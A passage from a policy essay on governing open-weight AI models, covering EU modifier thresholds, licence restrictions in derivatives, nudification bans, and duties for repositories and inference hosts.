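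Notice and testing duties should be easier to defend than a licence requirement, because they leave the developer free to publish. They would still be open to challenge, since requiring a company to report its results compels it to speak.

### A bargain instead of a licence

A government could also offer developers something in return for accepting tests, as Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, October 2026). The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a laboratory that claims this protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

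The three want to give developers an alternative to Chinese models, and they think unpredictable American releases are a main reason people choose the Chinese ones. The evaluation would work much like a licence, but only for companies that had accepted the bargain. The schedule is its weak point, because a laboratory committed to a release date has a reason to want a lenient evaluator. The evaluator therefore needs to be able to postpone the date without putting the company in breach. Publishing somewhat older models would help, because the laboratory would already have months of experience hosting them. However, the bargain offers nothing to Moonshot or Z.AI, which publish many of the models that worry US policymakers.

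### China's draft export controls

China is drafting rules that could reach those companies. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

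The exemption for public technology resembles the American one and would cover Kimi K3 and other models already published. The simplified licence, however, implies that a developer would need approval before the first open release of a model on the restricted list, even if approval came quickly. That would be a form of pre-publication licensing, which the United States has avoided. Its effect on safety would depend on what the ministry asks for. The ministry gives preventing misuse as one aim, but a licence that checks only whether a release gives away valuable technology could approve a dangerous model and block a harmless one.

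The Chinese government also has reasons to keep approvals easy. Chinese companies publish weights partly to win acceptance abroad, and the government presents AI as a public good for all humanity. An article on Lawfare points out that this position gets harder to defend as models become more dangerous. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

### Rules stop at the border

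A national rule binds developers within that country's reach, but anyone with an internet connection can download a model published elsewhere. An American licensing rule would not have let the government directly block Kimi K3, because Moonshot trained it in China and could publish it without American permission. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign developers, who have some reason to comply because they could lose the European market. But a developer that doesn't care about European customers can ignore the Act, and people in Europe can still get a copy of its model.

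The case for refusing approval is weaker when a stronger model is already available. Suppose an American agency had blocked Ergo's release on 1 December because of its general ability. The stronger K3.1 Pro had already been available for about four weeks, so the refusal would have denied Amazon's customers a useful model and kept little from anyone else. The agency could have justified it only if Ergo had a specific dangerous skill that no published model could match.

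Opponents of restrictions have argued in Just Security that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that cutting Americans off from open models would leave those models available to everyone else, while American researchers lost the chance to examine them. These arguments are good ones against bans, especially bans on use, but they are weaker against testing, which delays a release by weeks and still lets most models be released.

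MacCarthy thinks a ban on a dangerous model could still work inside the country, because most people get weights from large platforms or run them on rented servers, and many of those companies are subject to American law. He points out that gun and copyright laws are worth having even though criminals break them. This argument is convincing for ordinary businesses and casual users, but much less so for the biological attack that Amodei fears, which one determined group with a private copy may be able to carry out.

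Both men would seek China's cooperation against that kind of danger. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. MacCarthy would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, and use that as leverage in talks that the two governments had planned to begin in September. He considers excluding open-weight models from the federal programme a mistake, partly because it gives up that leverage.

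An agreement would not need many countries at first. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 all come from China or the United States, so matching tests in those two countries would cover nearly all of the most important current releases. More countries would need to join as training became cheaper. Until there is an agreement, either government can download and test the other country's models once they are public. It would learn what its hospitals and software companies have to prepare for, but too late to stop the release.

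## When does someone who modifies a model take on duties for it?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it and publish a version that its developer has never tested. The AI Act's introductory recitals mention that people can turn one general-purpose model into another this way, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

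Most modifiers would find that hard to judge, so the Commission added an indicative threshold based on compute, the number of calculations used in training. The Commission will generally treat a modifier as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not.

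The rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. The Commission treats anything a developer later does to its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, so K3.1 Pro would count as a later stage of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Another company that had retrained K3 just as heavily might have become the provider of a new model.

### How far the new provider's duties reach

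For a model without systemic risk, new providers' duties are limited to their own changes. They must document the modification and the new training data, and their copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data they added. Those based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative. New providers do not have to reconstruct the original developer's records, which would often be impossible. Those who publish under a qualifying open-source licence can presumably use the same exemption as any other provider.

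Modifying a model with systemic risk brings much heavier duties. The Commission presumes that the new model has systemic risk too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the testing, risk assessment, incident reporting and security duties described earlier. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The guidelines don't expressly limit these duties to the modification, and such a limit seems hard to apply because a dangerous capability may come from the original training and the modification together.

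The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the threshold shows whom the Commission is likely to pursue.

### A worked example

As an illustration, take a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model with 40 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens of its own documents. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token:

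6 × (40 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 2.4 × 10^19 calculations

If the company doesn't know the original compute, its threshold is 3.3 × 10^24, about 140,000 times higher. It would have to train on roughly 14 trillion tokens to reach that, about as much text as developers use to train a large model from scratch.

When the original compute is known, the model's size largely cancels out because the parameter count is the same on both sides of the comparison. One third of the compute therefore means roughly one third of the original training tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. But even a determined attack can fall far below the threshold. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models, they used roughly 1/600 of the text needed to reach it.

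The fixed figures also make a modifier's limit depend, oddly, on whether the original model's training compute is known. If a developer used 10^26 calculations and published that number, a modifier could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 without becoming a provider. If the developer kept the number secret and nobody could estimate it, the limit would be a tenth of that. This hardly matters at present because so few people come near either figure. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion now and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

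### Cheap changes and the case for a high threshold

The obvious criticism is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that people can cheaply undo a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. Cheap changes can also make a model more capable. The paper cites a study by Davidson and colleagues of improvements made after the main training, including fine-tuning and teaching a model to use tools. Most of these raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

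Extra training does not always make a model much more capable. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, using far better methods than most modifiers have, but this had little effect. The amount of compute used to modify a model is therefore a reasonable sign that someone may have added a lot of ability, but it is almost useless for telling whether the safeguards are still there.

The Commission's general test could cover a dangerous change that uses little compute, because the test is whether systemic risk changes significantly, and the one-third figure is only indicative. However, the Commission says in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third of the original compute. A modifier who had stripped a model's safeguards with a thousandth of that compute could cite that sentence.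 The Commission could reply that the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. It would help if the Commission settled the point before such a case arises.

The usual argument for a high threshold is that a lower one would burden a very large number of harmless people. Hugging Face hosted more than 2.1 million models in October 2025. If a lower threshold covered only 1% of them, regulators would have to supervise some 21,000 models, many made by students, small firms and hobbyists. Williams and colleagues expect the costs to fall hardest on small organisations, and expect some of these to leave the market or ignore the rules. They also found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing harm, though they suspect this is partly because harm is difficult to trace to a modification.

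This is a good argument against a lower compute threshold, which would extend duties to mostly harmless modifiers and still miss the ways of removing safeguards that need the least compute. It is a much weaker argument against a rule based on something other than compute.

### Capability and purpose instead of compute

Williams and colleagues compare many possible criteria. These are the most relevant to open weights:

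| Criterion | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for the change | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap changes, and a modifier can stop just below the limit |
| Gain in capability | Probably a good guide to some risks | Somebody has to test the modified model |
| Changes to safety features | A fairly good guide to some risks | Does not show how much the change matters |
| Training on dangerous material, such as weapons data | Targets changes more likely to add danger | The boundary with ordinary science is hard to draw |

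They also object that nobody can measure a gain in capability until after the modification. But the modifier can still test the model before publishing it, which is when any duty to test should apply.

Their own proposal combines several criteria and would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model. These people would have duties if they had knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or if they had other reasons to believe the change could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a marked gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a lot of compute. For compute, they suggest starting at perhaps 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model. With the EU's systemic-risk figure, that would be 10^24 calculations, still about 40,000 times more than in the worked example.

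Modifiers covered by the proposal would register with an authority. They would then have to show either that the change did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with the added risk, for example by restoring safeguards or using the model only in a restricted setting. Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, then regulate modifiers directly if enough harm still occurred.

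Waiting has a drawback with open weights, because derivatives published in the meantime stay available. Many of the duties they suggest for original developers, such as monitoring fine-tuning and revoking access, are also impractical once the weights are public, as they acknowledge. The duty for those who knowingly alter safeguards could reasonably come first. It would not affect the great majority of modifiers, who want to adapt a model to their business or language. The people it targets are unlikely to register, but it would still give a regulator a clear reason to act against an organisation that openly publishes models without safeguards.

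A rule about deliberate changes does not cover changes that weaken safety by accident. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for finding and repairing safety lost in fine-tuning, describes the person who did the fine-tuning as best placed to do this work. That person has the original model, the new one and the training data. A company that publishes a derivative could reasonably be expected to repeat the original safety tests and report any decline. Expecting a lasting repair is less reasonable, because it is not yet known whether repairs survive further fine-tuning.

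### Do licence restrictions survive in derivatives?

A developer can also try to bind modifiers through the licence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) allow people to modify a model but prohibit listed harmful uses, and that people who publish derivatives generally have to pass these prohibitions on. Google's Gemma licence similarly restricts uses such as making pornography, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) quotes its requirement that anyone sharing a derivative give recipients a copy of the agreement.

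Most leading models have no use restrictions to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive open-source licences, which can't restrict what people use a model for. Another 17.8% had custom licences with acceptable-use rules, and 3.4% had the Gemma licence.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested what happens to existing restrictions as models are modified. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified just over a million links between a parent model and a model made from it. They selected 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification. A program checked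 the licences for restrictions. In a sample of 200 licences that a person also checked, 96% of the licences the program flagged contained restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that contained them.

The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, a rate that implies a fall of about 80% over three steps. Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public record was good enough to judge a descendant's position, including cases where its licence contradicted its parent's. After one step, it was good enough for only 38% of models. The figure was higher at some of the next few steps, but it fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because fewer than a fifth of the models there can be audited from public information.

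The first modification to a model probably matters more in practice than the seventh. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads were of models that had been modified two or more times. An inspector who could reliably audit direct derivatives would therefore cover most of what people download, but the evidence is currently missing or unclear for 62% of those derivatives.

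Carelessness probably explains much of the loss. Permissive licences require little more than a copy of the licence and a copyright notice, yet *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found both in only 3.2% of the permissively labelled models it checked. *Don't Trust the Label* (Hassan, 2026) cites a finding that 65% of models on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence label. Restrictions are lost even more often when developers build a model into an application. According to *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), only 0.4% of applications using models with special AI licences kept those licences' obligations.

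Some modifiers don't disclose the original model either. *Output derivatives clause*, a post on a mailing list for reviewing open-source licences, gives the example of the programming-tool company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it. If an established company can fail to disclose the original model, it is unrealistic to rely on anonymous modifiers to do so.

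Xu and colleagues simulated three ways for a repository to fill in missing information. Two copied restrictions down from a model's ancestors, but neither moved the seven-step horizon until the repository applied the rule to more than half of the models with missing information, because many of those models had no ancestor with a clear licence. The third made every modifier declare a licence, and treated a model as restricted if there was nothing to inherit. Applying it to three-quarters of the models moved the horizon to about 20 steps, although the result varied widely between simulations. Part of that improvement comes from the default, because a model can count as auditable when the repository has assigned it a restriction that no developer chose.

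The study measures public evidence of restrictions, which does not establish whether they are legally binding. Deleting a restriction from a model's page may not release the modifier from it, and a restriction that remains there may be unenforceable. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) notes that such use restrictions are neither standardised nor tested in court. Regulators should therefore not rely on a licence restriction as a safeguard for later derivatives.

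### Bans on derivatives made for abuse

Lawmakers have banned some derivatives for their purpose, regardless of how much the modifier changed. The clearest case is the ban on "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this ban to the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, and a parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

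The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists three groups covered by the ban. The first is anyone who places a system on the EU market for the purpose of making this material. The second is anyone who places a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it from making the material, even if the system has an innocent purpose. The third is deployers who use a system to make the material. A modifier who turns an ordinary image model into an undressing app belongs to the first group, even if the change took little computing.

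The ban has gaps for open weights. It covers AI systems, and a file of weights may not be one until somebody adds the software that makes it usable. Placing a product on the market also requires a commercial activity, even if the product is free, so a hobbyist who gives away a derivative might argue that the ban doesn't apply. The ban does not cover possessing a system. Private individuals are not deployers under the Act, so other laws have to cover what they make at home.

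The second group creates a problem for developers of general image models. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) lists possible safeguards, including training-data filtering, refusal training, classifiers on requests and outputs, and prompt moderation. Filtering is the most likely to keep working once the weights are public. If what counts as "reasonable" depends on how a developer distributes its model, open-weight developers will have to rely mainly on removing sexual images and images of children from the training data. A stricter reading could in effect ban open-weight image models.

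The United Kingdom has taken a different approach to child abuse images. Williams and colleagues describe an offence in the Crime and Policing Bill, as it stood in early 2025, that targets AI models optimised to create such images. When the government announced the offence that February, it proposed making it illegal to possess, create or distribute these models, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence therefore applies to people who modify models for this purpose, people who pass those models on, and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy, but not to the developer of a general model that somebody else has optimised for abuse.

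| Who | EU ban | UK offence, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Company selling an app made to undress people in photographs | Bound | Bound only if the model is optimised for child abuse images |
| Developer marketing a general image system without reasonable safeguards | Bound | Not bound |
| Business using a system to make the banned images | Bound | Bound only if it has a model optimised for child abuse images |
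| Private individual keeping a model optimised for child abuse images | Probably not bound, though other criminal law may apply | Bound |

A possession offence suits open weights unusually well because it doesn't need an operator who controls every copy. Each holder is responsible for one copy and can comply by deleting it. But the offence only works for a model with no legitimate use outside authorised testing. Most people who have K3.1 Pro use it for ordinary programming, so Parliament could not sensibly make possessing it a crime on the grounds that it might help a hacker.

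Bans also need enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, and Euronews (2026) explains that national authorities can order unsafe AI products off the market. Authorities can trace a website through its address and usually through its payments, but the police will find a modified model on a private computer only if something else leads them to its owner.

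## What can be required of those who host the weights or run the model for others?

Few people who use a large open-weight model manage without help from a company. They usually get the file from a repository. Unless they own expensive hardware, they also need an inference provider, or a cloud company that rents them a server on which to run the model themselves. A regulator can find these companies and give them duties, but some of them have much more control than others:

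| | Repository | Inference provider | Cloud company renting out servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop supplying the model? | Yes, but downloaded copies remain | Yes | Yes, by closing the customer's server |
| Does it know the customer? | Only if it requires a login, and then perhaps only an email address | Usually, through billing | Usually, through billing |
| Can it see what people ask the model? | No | Yes, unless it has promised not to look | Usually not |
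| Can it stop misuse while it is happening? | No | Yes | Yes, once it learns of the misuse |

An inference provider is therefore close to an operator in the Seveso sense. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that hosts that run models for users may be able to monitor use much as an app developer can. Some companies both distribute the weights and run the model. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3, for example, offers the files for download and lets visitors chat with the model through an inference provider.

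### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers companies that store information for their users, including repositories. A repository must give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content, with a notice that explains why the content is illegal and exactly where it is. The repository must then decide promptly, tell the person who complained what it decided, and give the uploader reasons if it removes the file. If it knows that a file is illegal and does not act quickly, it can lose its protection from liability. It does not have to search for illegal files, because the Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor.

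This works for a model that is illegal in itself, but most dangerous models are legal. Suppose a security researcher tells Hugging Face that GLM-5.3 can write working attacks on software. Even if Hugging Face agreed, it would have no duty to remove the model, because Z.AI published it lawfully. The Act has stronger rules for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. But a site for software developers could distribute very dangerous files without reaching that threshold.

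Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, explain why platform law is a poor fit for model repositories. A model is partly content, since it can reproduce material from its training data, but it is also a tool that people can use in ways its maker never intended. A moderator can decide whether a photograph breaks the rules by looking at it, but judging a model requires predicting how people will use it. Gorwa and Veale found that repositories were largely regulating themselves, because neither platform law nor AI law was written for them.

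The Commission's power to request a model's withdrawal under the AI Act does not cover independent repositories. The EU could close part of this gap by linking the Act to its rules on illegal content. If the law treated copies of a withdrawn model as illegal content, an ordinary notice would be enough to make repositories in the EU market take them down, and new copies would be harder to find.

### What repositories have removed

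Repositories have removed models without a legal order. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company had no content policy for such a case, and Gorwa and Veale describe how it held a public discussion on the model's page about what to do. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the features that let visitors use it in one click. Staff later blocked access completely, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

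GitHub, which Gorwa and Veale also study, had already faced this problem with hacking software. Since 2021 it has allowed code that both attackers and defenders use, but it may restrict access when somebody uses GitHub itself to deliver an attack. A similar rule would let a repository keep GLM-5.3 while removing a derivative that its maker advertises for crime.

Deepfakes are a clearer case because the model's page often makes the maker's purpose obvious. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models designed to imitate particular people, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 models analysed in detail, 96% targeted women, and the targets included both celebrities and Instagram users without large followings. Many descriptions suggested that the models were for making sexual images.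 The sites' terms prohibited such content, but the study found loopholes and weak enforcement. The true number of models is higher because some people keep theirs on their own computers or share them privately.

Civitai's ban on models of real people came the same month as the study. Users' efforts to save the banned models were part of a wider pattern, which *Monet* (2026) documents. It found that 997 image models tailored to harmful services, about 12% of those it studied on the archive site CivArchive, were no longer on Civitai but were still available to anyone through the archive. CivArchive keeps most of its files on Hugging Face, in a small number of collections, most of which have no meaningful description. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems, and users are unlikely to report a file if they cannot tell what it is. Only 11.68% of the collections containing these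 models had Hugging Face's label for material unsuitable for all audiences.

One repository was therefore storing what another had banned. A practical duty would be to share lists of removed files. Repositories can calculate a checksum, a short code that is the same for identical files, and refuse any upload whose code is on the list. This would catch exact copies, such as those an archive keeps, but not altered ones. It should also be compatible with the ban on general monitoring, because in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a platform to block content identical to something already found illegal. The lists would need an appeals process, because one site's mistake would otherwise spread to all the others.

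A repository can also control who downloads a file. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on Hugging Face, requires visitors to log in and wait for someone to review their request. Z.AI did not use this feature for GLM-5.3 itself, and the repository's record lists the model's files as ungated. Requiring approval is useful for a staged release to a few trusted testers, but it is a poor permanent safeguard because the files can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did.

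Alibaba's ModelScope, a large Chinese repository, is subject to China's Cybersecurity Law, which requires companies that run online services to stop the spread of prohibited information when they find it, and to report it. Prohibited information includes political material that would be legal in Europe, so Chinese and European repositories that follow their local laws may remove quite different models.

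China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also addressed open-source communities in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, issued on 14 September 2026. As Tse and colleagues summarise the committee's position, developers and communities should write shared rules, tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and a warning will not deter a criminal, but following them would take little effort. A repository could automatically copy the warning to the page of every derivative whose modifier names the original model, which would help with the loss of information that Xu and colleagues measured.

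Hugging Face, the largest repository, may soon have a new owner. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a 2026 Nvidia post titled "NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face". Nvidia could easily pay for more moderators, but its chip sales give it a reason to keep restrictions light.

### Duties for inference providers

An inference provider can do most of what a developer does for a hosted model, but the AI Act has no category designed for it. A company that runs somebody else's model unchanged is not the model's provider under the Act, and the roles of distributor and deployer apply to AI systems rather than models. The Digital Services Act may not cover inference providers either, since it deals with storing customers' information and they mainly perform calculations. Tse and colleagues nevertheless regard customer checks and usage monitoring by hosts and other deployers as the main controls left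 after a model's weights are published.

A host needs to have customer checks in place before an emergency, or it may have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did in June. A law could require identity checks only for customers who use a lot of computing power or want a model's strongest hacking abilities, since checking every customer would be excessive for a service that mostly helps people write emails. A company hosting GLM-5.3 could make organisations register first, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their most capable hacking models.

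A cloud company that only rents out servers should have lighter duties. It can verify who is paying and act on complaints, but its business customers would reasonably object if it read their data. It could still be required to preserve records when the police ask and to shut down a server being used for an attack.

Monitoring means looking for patterns such as one account testing hundreds of unrelated websites for weaknesses. The provider should also have to say exactly which version of a model it runs. OctoAI's name for WizardLM-2 did not identify the exact version. A published checksum of the weights would identify an unmodified model. For a modified one, the provider could name the original and repeat the basic safety tests.

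Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. A hospital that cannot accept this can run its own copy of the model. For other customers, the law could limit how long providers keep records and allow people to read them only after an automated warning.

Providers are also well placed to report incidents. If the hospital attacker in the earlier example had used an inference provider instead of a private copy, the provider might have the prompts, the payment details and the time of each request. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident that affects their own services. A new duty could set the same deadline for reporting serious attacks that customers carry out with a hosted model, and require the provider to tell the model's developer as well as the authorities.

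Closing a user's account achieves little if they can quickly open another with a competitor. Tse and colleagues recommend that providers share early warnings and respond jointly to incidents. They also suggest that misuse of comparable hosted models can indicate what people are probably doing with downloaded ones. Providers could share technical signs of an attack fairly freely, but sharing customers' names needs more care because a mistaken warning could shut an innocent business out of every service at once.

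### Z.AI's security review for large hosts

Z.AI has tried to impose a duty on hosts by contract. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, quote the relevant clause of the GLM-5.3 licence. It applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service" business and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. They must pass Z.AI's security review before using the model or a derivative for any commercial purpose. The review's scope and method are to be "reasonably determined by Z.AI".

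*GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, an analysis by the Italian company noze, explains that a Model as a Service business is one that lets outsiders run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. The clause excludes finished products that use the model for particular features, and companies that only pass requests on to another host.

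The clause would affect companies such as Amazon and Microsoft if they offered GLM-5.3 to their cloud customers, though they are among the hosts most likely to have good security already. A start-up with no customer checks could offer the same model to anyone, because the clause depends on a host's revenue rather than its behaviour. Z.AI also released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, with no review.

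Other Chinese developers have also adopted terms for hosts, which suggests that safety may not be the only motive. Brand and Lambert report that MiniMax M3's licence, like Kimi K3's, requires some companies to sign a commercial agreement, and that it also prohibits some uses. A developer could use a review it controls to check safety, to bargain for payment, or both.

Only Z.AI could enforce the clause. It would probably notice a breach, since cloud companies advertise the models they offer, but it would then have to sue, perhaps in a foreign court. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, and Brand and Lambert point out that the licence does not define "affiliates". US export controls might also be an obstacle. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, on a list that restricts exports of American technology to it. An American cloud company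 might therefore need a US export licence before it could give Z.AI technical details of its security.

Neither a government agency nor the victim of an attack could use the clause. It also requires the host to pass a review only once, before it starts, and does not require it to keep its controls in place or report misuse afterwards. A public version would work better if it applied to any host of a model above a set level of dangerous capability, whatever the host's revenue. The reviewer should be independent of the developer, follow published criteria and be able to review the host again later.

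### How much use is out of reach?

Duties on hosts cover only the people who need a host. For the largest models, hardware still keeps most people in that position. KIberblick lists the sizes of GLM-5.3, which has about 753 billion parameters. In full it takes up 1,508 GB, or 16 bits for each parameter. Compressed versions store each number less precisely:

| Version of GLM-5.3 | Size | Bits per parameter (approximate) | Hardware that could load it |
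|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1,508 GB | 16 | A group of data-centre chips |
| Moderately compressed | 467 GB | 5 | A desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, just |
| Most compressed | 217 GB | 2.3 | A machine with 256 GB of memory |

The 512 GB computer costs a little over €10,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a criminal group. The smallest version loses noticeable quality. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much bigger and would need about 800 GB even at the same 2.3 bits per parameter.

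Slow hardware also limits attackers. Z.AI's launch results for exploiting software flaws used a two-hour limit. According to noze, Z.AI calculated this time from a speed of 115 tokens a second instead of measuring it with a clock. If a home machine produced 10 tokens a second and spent nearly all its time generating text, the same work would take about 23 hours. An attacker with one valuable target could wait that long, but one who wanted to attack thousands of organisations would need many machines and would probably have to rent them from a company that could notice the attacks.

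There seem to be no public figures on how much people use open-weight models through hosts and how much on their own machines. Download counts only hint at the split. On 2 September, noze found 94,403 downloads of the full GLM-5.3 and 74,544 of one set of compressed versions, which people mostly make to run on smaller machines. GLM-5.3-Flash, with 321 billion parameters, had 441,348. These counts show strong interest in running the models locally. But a provider can serve thousands of customers from one download, while a hobbyist may download a model and find that it will not run. Nearly all use could therefore be hosted, or much of it could be on people's own machines.

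Small models are mostly beyond the reach of these duties. Many language models run on a laptop, and image models of the kind used for deepfakes run on a gaming computer, so the repository may be the last company involved. Developers are also fitting more ability into smaller models, and ordinary computers are gaining memory. A duty on inference providers that covers most use of a given level of skill today may therefore cover much less of it in three years. It makes sense to concentrate these duties on the newest and largest models, and to use the time before such skills reach ordinary computers to fix the weaknesses those skills could be used to exploit.

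### Do strict hosts push misuse to lax ones?

If some hosts check their customers and watch for misuse, attackers can go to hosts that don't or run a model themselves. Recent evidence indicates that they have these options. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using software built for testing an organisation's own defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC had expected most criminal groups to adapt commercial and open-source models rather than build their own.

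CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI. Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst, said older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, worked well enough for many of these groups. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and gave the model only basic instructions, and the model found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

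This partly supports the objection. Strict rules at the best-known companies will not stop a group that is satisfied with an old model, and they may make misuse harder to see. Discussing Anthropic's misuse reports, Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can observe only its own models and that more skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. If reported misuse falls at strict hosts, attackers may have moved elsewhere rather than given up.

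But neither article says how many of the attackers ran open models on their own machines and how many used an inference provider. The difference matters because the duties described above can constrain attackers who use a provider. The trade in resold access also shows that some attackers still find hosted models worth paying for. A host that checks only the name on an account will identify the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Without having to identify every end user, the host can look for accounts whose requests come from many unrelated people, limit how much a new account can use, and cancel stolen access keys quickly.

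An attacker who moves to another host may also find it slower, less capable or more likely to cheat its customers. These drawbacks will deter some casual offenders, but probably few organised groups. A legal duty on every host that serves a country's market would do more than voluntary rules, because a lax host could no longer win customers from a careful one by skipping the checks. The duty would not reach foreign hosts, so the authorities would have to rely on cooperation abroad or on the companies that supply those hosts with payment services and computing power.

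Strict limits on hosted models can also drive away defenders, as when Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help contain the July attack on its systems. The Stack, a technology news site, identifies the model as GLM-5.2 and reports that government restrictions on AI for cybersecurity had kept Hugging Face from using Anthropic's newest models. Hosts could reduce this problem by approving hospitals, security firms and software maintainers in advance, so that they don't have to prove their intentions during an attack.

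The NCSC's advice was mostly for the organisations under attack. None of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit was new, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. The attacks were also easy to detect because the software made many attempts very quickly, although the agency warned that future tools might be harder to spot. Installing updates and monitoring its network protects an organisation whether the attacker uses a strict host, a lax one or a home computer.

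## Who is liable for harm after the developer has lost control?

An injured person can sue a developer for publishing a dangerous model even if the developer can no longer change or withdraw it. The claim concerns the decision to publish, which the developer did control. But the victim has to connect the injury to a particular model and find a defendant who can pay, and open weights make both harder.

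### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

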